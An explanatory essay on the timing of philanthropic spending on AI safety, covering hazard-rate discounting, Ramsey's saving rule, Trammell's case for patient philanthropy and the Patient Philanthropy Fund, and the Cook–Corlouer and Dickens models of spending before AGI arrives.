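# Setback risk and the timing of spending on AI safety

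## The choice between spending now and investing, and how risk enters it

A donor with $100 million for AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm, has to decide when to spend it. She could pay for researchers, computing time and policy groups this year, or she could set up an endowment, investing the money now to spend on the same cause later. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, the fund would grow to about $272 million in 20 years and buy nearly three times as much work. But that work may come too late, because companies may already have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. The fund may also fail, or a catastrophe may strike. One kind is a catastrophic setback, in which people survive but civilisation falls back to the technology of at least 100 years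 earlier, and later generations may have to develop advanced AI again.

One contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic have perhaps $400 billion in philanthropic assets at current valuations. Advice on when to spend differs widely. The philosopher Will MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give away 5% of its present philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replied that 30–50% would be closer to right. For the donor with $100 million, that means giving either $5 million or $30–50 million over about three years.

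### Survival under a constant hazard

Nobody knows the date on which a fund will fail or a catastrophe will strike, so economists describe such events by a hazard rate: the chance per year that the event happens, if it has not happened yet. Suppose a 1% hazard hangs over the fund. Its chance of surviving one year is 0.99, of surviving two years 0.99 × 0.99, and so on. If the danger is present at every moment of the year, the product becomes

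S(t) = e^(−ht),

where h is the hazard rate, t the number of years and S(t) the chance that the event has still not happened. At 1% a year, survival is 90% over 10 years, 61% over 50 and 37% over 100. A risk that looks negligible in any one year is more likely than not to have struck within 70. Independent hazards add, so a 1% risk of one disaster and a 0.5% risk of another make a combined hazard of 1.5%.

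Under the formula, a yearly hazard lowers an investment's expected return by the same amount. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) generally assumes a 5% return after inflation. With continuous compounding, $1 at that rate becomes e^(0.05 × 20), or $2.72, after 20 years. If a 1% yearly hazard can wipe the money out, it has an 82% chance of lasting that long, so its expected value is 0.82 × $2.72, or $2.23, the same as if it had earned 4% without the hazard. That figure is an average over two possible outcomes, in which the donor has either $2.72 or nothing.

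The hazard rate is usually a guess, and this uncertainty lowers the rate the donor should apply to distant dates. Suppose she thinks the true annual hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. For the coming year she should use the average, 1.05%. Over a century, the chance of survival is 90% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one. These average 52%, which is what a steady hazard of 0.65% a year would give. This rate is below 1.05% because a world that lasts a hundred years is probably one with the lower hazard. The biologist Peter Sozou made the general argument in 1998 that someone who does not know a constant hazard, and learns about it as time passes, will apply a lower rate to the far future than to the near future.

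### How much to spend each year

In expectation the fund in this example gains 4% a year for ever, so a donor who simply wanted the largest expected sum would never spend a cent. Diminishing returns give her a reason to stop waiting. The first million dollars a year pays for the best project in the field and the hundredth million for something a good deal weaker, so it makes sense to spread the spending over many years. In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how a nation should strike this balance between consuming and saving. The same mathematics serves a donor who is the only funder of her cause. (If there are other funders, she also has to predict what they will spend, and when.)

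She chooses a spending plan c(t) that makes the following total as large as possible:

∫ e^(−δt) u(c(t)) dt, from now onwards without end.

Here u(c) is the benefit from spending at the rate c, δ is the yearly discount rate on future benefits, and r is the return on money still in the fund. The curvature η measures how fast the benefit of an extra dollar falls as spending rises. At η = 1, each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, and an extra dollar does half as much good once spending has doubled. At η = 2, it does a quarter as much.

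On the best plan, she cannot gain by moving a dollar from one year to another. A dollar that she holds back for t years turns into e^(rt) dollars, while the calculation marks down its benefit by the factor e^(−δt). Spending therefore has to rise at (r − δ)/η a year, the pace at which diminishing returns exactly offset the gain from waiting. The fund, meanwhile, grows at r minus the share s that she spends. Fund and spending have to grow in step, so r − s = (r − δ)/η, and hence

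s = (δ + (η − 1)r)/η.

If r = 5%, δ = 1% and η = 2, the share is (1% + 5%)/2, or 3%, so the donor spends about $3 million in the first year. The fund grows by 2% a year, and after 20 years she is spending about $4.5 million a year out of $149 million. If η = 1, the return drops out of the formula and she spends δ, or 1% of the fund, each year whatever her investments earn. A higher return makes each saved dollar grow more, but it also leaves the later years better funded, so an extra dollar is less useful then, and at η = 1 these two effects cancel.

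With a 5% return, the rule gives these yearly spending shares:

| Discount rate δ | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.3% | 3% |
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 8.3% | 7.5% |

In every column, a higher δ means faster spending, so if risk enters the calculation only through δ, it can never be a reason to save. The effect of the curvature, η, changes direction where δ equals the return. The formula can give a negative spending rate when η is below 1. At η = 0.5 and δ = 1% it gives −3%, which indicates that no best plan exists, because the donor can improve on any plan by waiting a little longer.

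Satchell and Thorp, in *Discounting and Consumption Over an Uncertain Horizon*, worked through a similar problem for family trusts, whose money has no further use once the family has died out. If the family's yearly chance of dying out is constant, it adds to any discount rate the trustees already apply, and they should spend permanently more than an immortal family would. Satchell and Thorp then used British birth statistics to estimate how long one line of descent would last. It lasted about six generations on average, and its risk of dying out fell as the generations passed. For a cautious trust that expected a 4.75% return, this risk raised the best initial spending share by about a tenth of a percentage point, to about 1.65% a year from 1.54% for a trust with no end in sight.

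### Why risk justifies a discount when time alone does not

Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to discount a benefit merely because it comes later, although Satchell and Thorp point out that he went on to use a positive rate in the same work. Over centuries, such discounting gives strange results. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh says in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) that, at a discount rate of 5%, Christopher Columbus's life would outweigh the lives of all 8 billion people alive today.

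If the same 5% is instead a yearly chance of human extinction, the chance that humanity lasts another 500 years is e^(−25), or about one in 70 billion. A donor could reasonably ignore the people of that era because they would almost certainly never exist. The arithmetic is the same as in the Columbus case, but the discount now reflects how likely there are to be any people to help, rather than when they are born. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, relied on this distinction. Nicholas Stern and his team saw no ethical case for discounting mere distance in time, but they kept a rate of 0.1% a year for the possibility of extinction. Leigh's lecture expresses the same idea with a survival term that equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. Under a constant hazard h, the expected value of that term at time t is e^(−ht), so the hazard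 acts as a discount rate.

In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, Mintz-Woo (2019) would allow a discount for extinction and any other event that meets two conditions. The event must be exogenous, which means its causes lie outside the model used to make the decision. And once it has happened, the rest of the future must have the same value whichever option the decision-maker chose. If an asteroid kills everyone in 2050, for example, it no longer matters whether a government built a railway in 2030. An analyst can then leave the asteroid out of the model and discount the railway's later benefits by the probability of such an event, without putting a value on the end of the world.

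Several philosophers reject discounts of this kind. Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued that if later benefits are less probable, one should discount for the improbability rather than for time, and John Broome has argued similarly. Mintz-Woo considers this a false choice, because discounting for a probability that falls at a steady yearly rate produces a discount rate. That seems right, as long as the probability does fall steadily. Writing about climate change, Simon Caney went further and held that risk justifies no discount at all, and that it makes no difference to the assessment whether a harm is certain or 85% likely. His concern is partly with human rights, and the position has some appeal for a duty not to violate them. But it is of little help to a donor choosing between $100 million of work today and an 82% chance of $272 million of work in 20 years, because the probability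 is a large part of the difference between her options.

### Extinction, a lost endowment and a setback

Official discount rates tend to combine very different disasters in one number. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the British manual for judging public projects, had a headline rate of 3.5% until October 2026. The rate is now 3%, according to the University of York (2026), whose researchers carried out the review behind the change. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* divided the 3.5% into 0.5% for impatience, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for the expectation that people will be richer in future. The 1% covers risks such as natural disasters unconnected to the project, plus a small premium for risks that move with the whole economy. If the 1% were entirely an annual risk of extinction, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a century, far below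 the 90% that Stern's figure implies. Combining these risks may do little harm when judging a railway, but a donor to AI safety has to separate them, because extinction, the loss of her endowment and a setback affect her choice in different ways.

After extinction there is no future to help, so neither the money the donor saved nor the work she paid for has any further value. Extinction by asteroid therefore meets both of Mintz-Woo's conditions, but extinction by AI fails his requirement that the cause lie outside the model, because the donor's purpose is to make it less likely. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* makes the risk depend on the spending plan, since in its model humanity dies out if funders have not paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives.

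Even the risk of extinction by an asteroid may matter less to the timing of spending than Ramsey's rule implies. The rule assumes that spending does good in the year it happens, but research on how to control AGI does most of its good when AGI arrives. Suppose AGI is 20 years away, and compare $1 of research now with $2.72 of research shortly before AGI arrives. A 1% yearly risk of extinction reduces the expected value of each by 18%, so the later research keeps its advantage of 2.72 to 1.

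The loss of the endowment alone is a different matter. A state may seize the assets, a manager may steal them, or the trustees may gradually turn to other purposes. The future remains and still needs help, but the money is gone. Research that the donor paid for earlier is still there, so the hazard falls only on what she saved, and the advantage of waiting drops to 2.23 to 1. This is the cleanest case in which risk favours spending early. It also leaves her a defence that she lacks against extinction: donors who share her aims can hold their money in different countries and institutions, so that one failure does not ruin them all. (If she expects to lose only part of the fund, a lower assumed return is the simpler way to allow for it.)

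After a catastrophic setback, humanity still has a future, but a donor's money is probably gone, because shares and bank deposits are worth little without the companies, records and courts that stand behind them. In this respect a setback resembles the loss of an endowment and favours spending early. But it may also destroy the safety research. And if it comes after the first AGI, the survivors' descendants may have to repeat the dangerous period by making a second attempt at advanced AI. Any money or knowledge that lasted until then might do a great deal of good. Leigh's lecture divides disasters by whether recovery is possible, which would place most setbacks alongside wars and depressions, but for a donor concerned with AI, recovery brings the danger back. What she saved or bought beforehand could still matter after a setback, so a setback fails Mintz-Woo's second condition, and adding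 its hazard to δ would assume from the start that it is a reason to spend sooner.

Writers on the timing of donations have reached four different conclusions. Advocates of patient philanthropy would invest for decades or even centuries. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, argue that funders should spend faster, before AGI arrives. MacAskill and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, argue for keeping most of the money until AI is speeding up AI research very sharply. MacAskill has separately argued that the risk of setbacks strengthens the case for saving, because humanity may need a second attempt.

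## The case for investing for the long run

The economist Philip Trammell has made the fullest case for patient philanthropy, in which a donor invests charitable money for a long time because she expects it to do more good later. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020), he concluded that patient funders should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. In an interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he noted that American shares returned more than 7% a year over the past century, enough to double money roughly every ten years and multiply it about a thousandfold in a hundred. Doing good also becomes more expensive as the world gets richer, but Trammell argues that investments usually grow faster than this cost.

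### Why a patient funder gains by waiting

Suppose a safe investment turns $1 into $1.06 in a year. Anyone with a dollar can make that trade, so the typical investor must value $1 today about as much as $1.06 next year. Part of the difference arises because people will be richer next year, so the same improvement in someone's life will cost more. If it costs 4% more, investors need an extra 4 cents to break even. The remaining 2 cents compensate them for their impatience, since most people care less about their wellbeing next year than this year, and less about their descendants than about themselves. A funder who cares equally about both years earns the 6%, pays 4% more for the same improvement, and comes out about 2% ahead. At that rate, the funder can do about 22% more good by waiting ten years, and more than seven times as much by waiting a century.

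Land prices give a rough idea of how little most buyers care about the distant future. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that a hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright. An investor could buy a plot, lease it out for a century, and so secure all later use of the land for about a tenth of the price. At these prices, buyers must be discounting distant rents by about 2.3% a year more than they expect rents to rise.

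Trammell also considered a deliberately unfavourable case, in which global poverty disappears and a patient fund can help only the rich. Incomes grow by 2% a year and the fund by 4.4%. After 279 years, investors in developed countries are 250 times richer than they are today, so each extra dollar does them very little good, but the fund has grown 165,000-fold. On his figures, giving the money to those investors would create more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people now. The result assumes a utilitarian view that gives no extra weight to the badly off, and that more money always improves people's lives at least slightly. Trammell uses the case to set a minimum for what waiting could achieve, since a real fund would look for something better to do. He does not recommend such gifts.

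A fund that waits might find better uses for its money as people learn more. A donor in 1820 could not have paid for insecticide-treated bed nets, and did not know that germs cause disease. A fund can also wait for an unusually important moment, such as the writing of a constitution that will last for centuries. Trammell sets a high bar for such moments. He thought COVID-19 was unlikely to qualify, because most of the damage would fall within a few years and governments were already willing to spend on it.

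### Two funders with different patience

The case for waiting is stronger when less patient people fund the same cause. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), Trammell modelled several funders of one public good, which benefits everyone no matter who pays for it. Each funder has a fixed budget for the good and a different constant discount rate. The benefit at any moment depends on their total spending, with diminishing returns, and unspent money earns interest. In the simplest versions of the model, the impatient funder pays for everything in the early years and the patient funder pays for everything afterwards.

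Here is an example with illustrative numbers, which are not Trammell's. An impatient funder has $90 million and discounts future benefits at 5% a year. A patient funder has $10 million and discounts them at 1%. The return is 5%, and each doubling of total spending adds the same benefit (η = 1). Both settle their plans at the start. Each budget has to run out exactly, and total spending cannot jump when one funder takes over from the other, since somebody would then gain by moving money across the jump. These conditions fix the handover at year T, where

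e^(δ₁T) = 1 + (B₁δ₁)/(B₂δ₂).

B₁ and δ₁ are the impatient funder's budget and discount rate, and B₂ and δ₂ are the patient funder's. The right-hand side comes to 46, so T is about 77 years. Until then the impatient funder spends $4.6 million a year, while the patient funder spends nothing and her $10 million grows to $460 million. She then starts spending 1% of it a year, which is also $4.6 million, and raises the amount by 4% annually.

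If she, like the other funder, had spent 5% of her money each year, the two would have spent $5 million a year forever. At her discount rate, waiting is as good as multiplying all of that spending by six. The table shows how long she would wait if she held other shares of the combined $100 million, and if her discount rate were much closer to the other funder's 5%.

| Patient funder's share | Wait if she discounts at 1% | Wait if she discounts at 4% |
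|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77 years | 50 years |
| 50% | 36 years | 16 years |
| 90% | 9 years | 3 years |

Even a small difference in patience between funders can lead the more patient one to save for decades. A patient funder with little money waits longest, because the less patient funder's money already covers the early years. Trammell therefore thinks it is misleading to assume that all funders share one discount rate.

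Impatient funders can also take advantage of a patient one. If one patient and one impatient funder have $50 million each, the impatient funder spends $3 million a year, because he knows the patient one will pay later, and runs out after 36 years. Alone, he would spend $2.5 million a year. Trammell calls this a "first-mover advantage". In the model in his 2020 paper, the patient funder often does best to invest everything until she can afford to subsidise the others' later spending, which gives them a reason to hold money back. He considers the extreme possibility that a patient funder with little money should invest for centuries, until she owns a substantial share of the world's wealth.

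### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Benjamin Franklin tried something similar on a small scale. He left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be spent in full only after 200 years. By 1990 Boston's fund had grown to $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020). At 5% a year, each gift would have grown to about £17 million. Trammell blames part of the shortfall on Boston's choice of low-return municipal bonds.

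Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, wrote its report to decide whether to set up a long-term fund. It considered a hypothetical member who has $1 million and can either give it away now or put it in a share index fund for ten years. The model multiplied the financial return, the chance that the money would still go to good projects, and the change in how much good a dollar could do. Founders Pledge estimated that investing had a 70% chance of doing more good than giving now, and would do nine times as much good on average. The 90% range ran from a tenth as much to nearly 40 times as much.

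Investment returns explain little of the ninefold figure, since they would typically only double the money in ten years, before inflation. Most of the rest comes from a survey in which many experts saw a meaningful chance that donors would learn enough to make each dollar more than ten times as effective. The estimate for helping people alive today, where researchers already know much more, was only 2.1 times. Founders Pledge warned that the survey had important limits. It also treated other people's impatience as a separate, theoretical argument, so the ninefold estimate does not test Trammell's reasoning. Founders Pledge meant its advice for individual donors and said it became less valid for budgets above $100 million, where one donor's choice begins to affect the whole field.

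In November 2021 Founders Pledge launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund as a trust in Britain, with $1 million from its founding supporters. Trammell sits on its management committee. The fund invests in a global share index and plans to make large grants only when an extraordinary need or opportunity arises. Until then it gives away less than 1% of its money each year to stay practised at making grants. In *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024), Founders Pledge valued the fund at about $2.6 million and hoped to reach $10 million within a couple of years.

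Founders Pledge's page on the *Patient Philanthropy Fund* lists $3,249,320 as currently invested, well short of the $100 million at which the fund is due to become an independent charity. It is also due to become independent after ten years if it holds at least $10 million by then. To reach $10 million by 2031, it would have to triple in about five years, which would take substantial new donations as well as investment returns. The latest grant listed is $5,393, made in September 2025 to METR, an organisation that measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing. The fund's four annual grants since 2022 total about $12,000, while Founders Pledge directed $196 million to its recommended projects in 2025.

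Giving What We Can, which helps people choose where to donate, no longer recommends the fund. It now recommends only programmes chosen by evaluators it has investigated and decided to rely on, so the change is not a judgement on patient giving.

### How catastrophe enters the calculation

A patient funder does not ignore catastrophe. She counts it, along with the loss of the endowment, among the yearly hazards to her savings. Let r be the return, k the yearly rise in the cost of doing a given amount of good, and h the combined yearly hazard to the value of her savings. A dollar that she holds for t years then does, on average,

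e^((r − k − h)t)

times as much good as a dollar spent now. With the 6% return and 4% rise in costs from Trammell's example, a 1% hazard leaves her 2.7 times better off after a century. A 3% hazard leaves her with 0.37 times as much. Patience pays only while the return exceeds the other two rates combined.

Trammell points out that the market return (r) and the hazard rate (h) may move together. If everyone knows that humanity faces a 1% yearly risk of extinction, investors will want about 1% more in return for waiting, so the net reward for waiting stays the same. But markets do not compensate a donor for dangers that other investors fail to notice. Trammell suspects that interest rates rose little during the Cuban missile crisis because people did not know how great the danger was. Markets also do not compensate for the risk that a particular fund's trustees will misuse it. In his example,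 impatience adds 2% a year to the return, so uncompensated hazards of more than 2% a year would remove the reason to wait.

Past returns can also make waiting look safer than it was. Wiblin pointed out that average returns look much lower once they include stock markets that collapsed, such as Russia's and Germany's. Trammell agreed, which is why his paper does not use the American figure of 7%.

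In this framework a catastrophic setback raises h and is a reason to spend sooner. But Trammell imagines that a fund might save for moments such as the constitutional convention after a third world war, where a small amount of money might have great influence if it survived the war.

### Objections to waiting

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) argues that the people a donor wants to help could do the investing themselves. In its example, a donor has $10 billion for poor people. She can invest it in an index fund for a century at 7%, or give it to them now and let them invest it in the same fund. Either way the money grows to $8.68 trillion, but if she gives it now, the recipients own it from the start and can spend it whenever they need to.

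Trammell replied in the comments that this objection overlooks his main assumption. People are impatient and care too little about their descendants, so the best plan for a family over many generations is more patient than the one its living members would choose. Another commenter, groundsloth, added that if the donor wants to help people who will live in a hundred years, their ancestors will consume much of the money before it reaches them. That is true, but the ancestors' consumption counts too, and some of them can earn a higher return than a share index. One reader cited trials of cash transfers in which a durable metal roof returned at least 19% a year. The objection is weaker for AI safety, because there is no particular group of recipients who could hold the money and later buy the research themselves.

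Bouchard's other main argument is that the cost of saving a life may rise faster than the invested money grows. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million lives today. If the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million in 2126, and the $8.68 trillion it would grow to would save only about 1.16 million. That cost increase is about 7.5% a year, slightly more than the 7% return. Trammell answered that his argument requires only that some later date is probably better than today, not that the wait be exactly a hundred years. This answer preserves his theory but gives a donor little guidance, since she still has to predict how costs will change in her own field.

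The return also needs an adjustment for risk. Trammell's example uses a safe investment, whereas shares pay more partly because they can lose value. Suppose they return 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 16% a year. If a donor is the only funder of her cause and η = 1, this is worth no more to her than a safe return of 3.7%. At η = 2 the equivalent falls to 2.4%. (The deduction is half of η times the variance of the return.)

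Trammell sees an advantage in some kinds of uncertainty. A fund with an even chance of earning 10% a year for a century or nothing at all over that time will grow about 6,900-fold on average, compared with 130-fold at a steady 5%. But nearly all of that average comes from the outcome in which the fund is already enormous and an extra dollar does least. At η = 1, the good a sole funder does depends on how many times her money doubles, and the uncertain fund averages 6.9 doublings against 7.0 for the steady one. This matters less to a small donor among many, whose money hardly changes the total, unless the other donors' wealth rises and falls with the same shares.

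US law also makes waiting harder by requiring foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, although Trammell notes that trusts don't have to. At a 5% return, a foundation under this rule never grows, so the patient funder in the two-funder example would lose her entire sixfold gain. Supporters of higher payouts sometimes argue that a dollar of charity is worth more now than later, just as a dollar in the bank is. The law professor Michael Klausner disputed that analogy in *When Time Isn't Money* (2003) because a foundation is choosing between generations of beneficiaries.

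Many people would also object to a fund with no limit on its growth. Bouchard cites the philosopher David Thorstad's observation that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies, and expects other countries to ban it if such funds become very rich. In one case, an American named Holdeen tried to leave money in trust for a thousand years, and after his death his children sued, arguing among other things that the trust would take over the world. According to Trammell, the judge let them have the money. Such opposition is a serious problem for a plan to own a substantial share of the world's wealth, but much less so for a fund that hopes to reach $100 million.

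### If advanced AI is only years away

Most of the gain from patience comes from compounding over a very long time. Suppose AGI arrives in 20 years and spending after that date does no good. In the two-funder example, the patient funder with $10 million still lets the other go first, waiting 17 years and spending everything in the last three. But compared with copying his discount rate, this now benefits her only as much as a 0.25% increase in all spending would, roughly, whereas before the benefit was equivalent to a sixfold increase. She has no distant future to fund, and the two funders disagree very little about how to divide spending over 20 years.

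Trammell says in his interview that he would invest even if the next few centuries were exceptionally important, because a fund could do far more in year 350 than in year one. He thinks the case for spending now depends on the next ten years or so being exceptional, as many people who expect AGI soon believe they will be.

Founders Pledge acknowledged in 2024 that some donors were reconsidering patience because experts had come to expect advanced AI sooner. It suggested that these donors hedge by giving to both the Patient Philanthropy Fund and its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which spends on present dangers. In the same update, it projected that $2 million would grow to $16 million by 2054 and $128 million by 2084. Neither sum would be available in time to fund safety research before AGI if AGI arrives in the 2030s. The argument for waiting to learn more depends less on a distant date.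 Founders Pledge applied it to a ten-year wait, and a donor who expects to learn quickly which safety research works might still gain from a shorter one.

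## The case for spending before advanced AI arrives

Donors to AI safety face a deadline, because research on how to control AGI has to be ready before AGI arrives. Nobody knows when that will be, so each year a donor waits raises the chance that her money will come too late.

A simple calculation shows how soon AGI has to be for this danger to outweigh investment returns. If AGI has a constant yearly chance a of arriving, that chance reduces the return r on saved money just as the hazards to an endowment do. Research bought today counts whenever AGI arrives, so a dollar held for T years does, on average,

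e^((r − a)T)

times as much good as a dollar spent at once. At a 5% return, the two are equal when a is 5%, which gives AGI an even chance of arriving within 14 years. If the median date (the date by which AGI has an even chance of having arrived) is only seven years away, a dollar held for ten years does 0.61 times as much good as a dollar spent now. If the median is 28 years away, it does 1.29 times as much. The calculation leaves out diminishing returns.

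### A model with an uncertain deadline

In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer worked this reasoning into a detailed model. A single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants the highest possible chance that AGI goes well. The funder can buy research, which includes both safety knowledge and the people who have it. The funder can also buy influence over the companies developing AGI, through personal contacts or government policy. With their default inputs, money M, research R and influence I change each year as follows:

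M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c · y^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here x is yearly spending on research and y is yearly spending on influence. The small exponents mean steep diminishing returns within any one year. Doubling the research budget adds only 23% to that year's output, and doubling the influence budget adds 15%, so a steady programme achieves far more than a sudden rush. (In the terms used earlier, the curvature is 0.7 for research and 0.8 for influence.)

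Research loses 3% of its value each year as AI methods change. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, because a funder's contacts at one company matter less once another takes the lead. Influence also becomes more expensive as more groups compete for it, which the factor c represents. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much.

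Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is, and each can only partly make up for a lack of the other. The chance of success, Q, follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises. At first, extra work makes little difference, then the chance climbs steeply, and finally it levels off. The funder chooses the spending plan that makes this total as large as possible:

∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt.

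The term p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, and d is a yearly discount rate for other catastrophes. Work finished after AGI arrives adds nothing to the total.

The problem has no neat solution like Ramsey's rule, so Cook and Corlouer solved it by computer, using a method that can miss the best plan. The calculation needs around 40 inputs. Cook chose them and wrote, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more."

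### How fast the funder should spend

They concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. At the time, funders were spending at most 3%. The table gives the approximate average spending rate for 2022–2030 in nine cases. The figure in brackets is the proportional gain in the model's objective, the discounted chance of success, compared with spending a constant 4% a year.

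| Chance of success if AGI arrived in 2022 | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| 10% | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| 4% | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5–6.5% (+2%) |

In the middle case, tripling the spending rate from 4% to 12% would raise a 30% chance of success to about 34%. That is a large gain if human survival is at stake, but it also means a funder can miss the best rate by a wide margin and keep most of the benefit. The estimated gain over the field's projected spending was 15–50% in the original summary and 5–35% in a later version. Six of the nine cases in the table fall below 15%.

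The S-shaped curve explains the low rates in the bottom row. A funder who starts far from success and expects AGI late does best to save and spend more later, while one who expects AGI by 2030 has no time to do so. For the same reason, a funder with a tenth of the assumed $4 billion budget saves more, and one with ten times the assumed budget spends at a much higher rate.

Cook and Corlouer also ran a simulation that allowed for uncertainty in nearly all the inputs. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These figures are probably a better guide than the 35%, because funders do not know which of the nine cases they are in. They are still higher than the rate at which funders were spending.

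Trammell thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole budget, but found mistakes he considered large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of last-minute spending, after a warning that AGI was near, depended on whether the funder counted money in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assume no such spending. This error therefore doesn't affect the table, but other errors still could.

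Trammell also pointed out that a donor who controls only part of the budget has to consider how the others will respond. The percentages in the table apply to the field's combined capital, and the right rate for one donor can be very different. The field would have spent $120 million of its assumed $4 billion in a year at a 3% rate, and $480 million at 12%. If the field was spending at the lower rate, a donor with $100 million who favored the higher one could have spent everything in the first year and still left the field well short of $480 million.

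Another reader suspected either that such fast spending would do harm, perhaps by giving the field a reputation for waste, or that funders were already paying for every worthwhile project. The model allows for neither possibility, because its returns diminish smoothly but never reach zero, however much the funder spends. By October 2022 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, had given a total of $243.5 million to AI risk, about half the spending recommended in the middle case for a single year.

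### The discount for other catastrophes

The model's discount rate accounts for the risk of extinction from causes other than AI, the risk of lesser catastrophes that would make the funder's work useless, and the chance that somebody else solves the problem first. Cook and Corlouer set it at 2% a year, so success in 2100 is worth 21% as much as success in 2022.

One reader thought 2% a year was far too high for dangers other than AI, and the arithmetic supports the objection. A 2% annual hazard would mean a 79% chance of such an event by 2100, but the two modellers cited a synthesis of public forecasts that put the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 18%. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, that is about 0.25% a year, even if none of the risk comes from AI. The lowest rate in the modellers' own range of 0.5% to 5% was twice that. The chance that others will solve the problem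 might account for some of the difference, but the modellers doubted that a discount rate was a good way to represent it.

A higher discount rate leads to faster spending because success with an early AGI then counts for more than success with a late one. In the simple calculation at the start of this section, the discount rate, d, adds to the yearly chance of AGI, a, so holding a dollar does more good than spending it now only while the return, r, is greater than a + d. The table shows how much good a dollar does if held for ten years at a 5% return, compared with a dollar spent now.

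| Median AGI date | d = 0.25% | d = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years away | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 28 years away | 1.26 | 1.05 |

The choice of rate matters most to a donor who expects AGI late. If she expects it within a decade, she should spend soon whichever rate she uses.

The discount also treats a catastrophic setback the same as extinction, so the model can count a setback only as a reason to spend sooner. It leaves out what MacAskill calls Sisyphus risk, the extra existential risk from having to make a second attempt.

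Readers also questioned a result from the second version of the model, in which the funder builds up people, skills and trust as well as money. The funder makes the greatest effort after the single most likely date for AGI, provided AGI has not yet arrived. One reader wondered whether this was a reductio of the whole model, but it follows from the assumptions. The yearly probability of AGI peaks at the most likely date, so it changes little over the next year, while the funder's resources still grow by at least 20%. Waiting is therefore worthwhile until the probability falls faster than the resources grow.

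The most likely date can also be much earlier than the median. The model uses a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, so when the median is 2050, the most likely date is in the early 2030s. The weak point is the growth rate, because few movements keep growing by 20% a year for decades.

### A model with slower spending

In 2021 Michael Dickens had reached much lower figures with a simpler model. The donors in his model decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend on safety research, and invest the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before they have paid for enough research. If they have paid for enough, the benefit equals the logarithm of the money they have left.

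If the median AGI date was around 2050, the donors did best to invest everything while AGI was very unlikely, then spend about 3% a year within a few decades of the median. If the median was ten years away, they did best to spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% a year after that. If it was a century away, they did best to spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year from then on. The best spending rate never went above 5% a year.

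Much of the gap between the two models comes from how they value money left unspent when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer give it no value, whereas the donors in Dickens's model can still use it to do good. In an earlier draft, Dickens also gave it no value, and his donors spent a much larger share of their money each decade, in some cases all of it. He changed this because he thought it made the question trivial, since donors with only one use for their money should obviously spend a lot on it. The later version suits a donor with several causes, but the earlier draft is a better model for a fund that exists only to make AGI safe, unless MacAskill and Davidson are right that AGI is not a hard deadline.

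In Dickens's model, donors can also turn any amount of money into research at once, so they lose little by waiting and then spending heavily. In the other model, late spending has steeply diminishing returns, and influence keeps getting more expensive. Dickens's model also leaves out any yearly risk of other catastrophes.

Different growth rates also make the percentages hard to compare. Dickens's donors earn a market return, while Cook and Corlouer assumed that the field's capital was growing by 20% a year and would slow to 8.5%. A fund that grows by 20% and spends 12% still gets bigger. When Cook and Corlouer tried lower growth, the best spending rate fell but stayed above the field's actual rate.

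Their growth estimate soon looked too high. More than half of the $32.3 billion they counted across the wider effective altruism movement belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. Without his $17 billion, the movement's capital had grown by about 6% a year since 2015. Dickens's lower rates fit this slower growth better, but even he thought it more likely than not that donors concerned with the long-term future were spending too slowly.

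### Which work to pay for first

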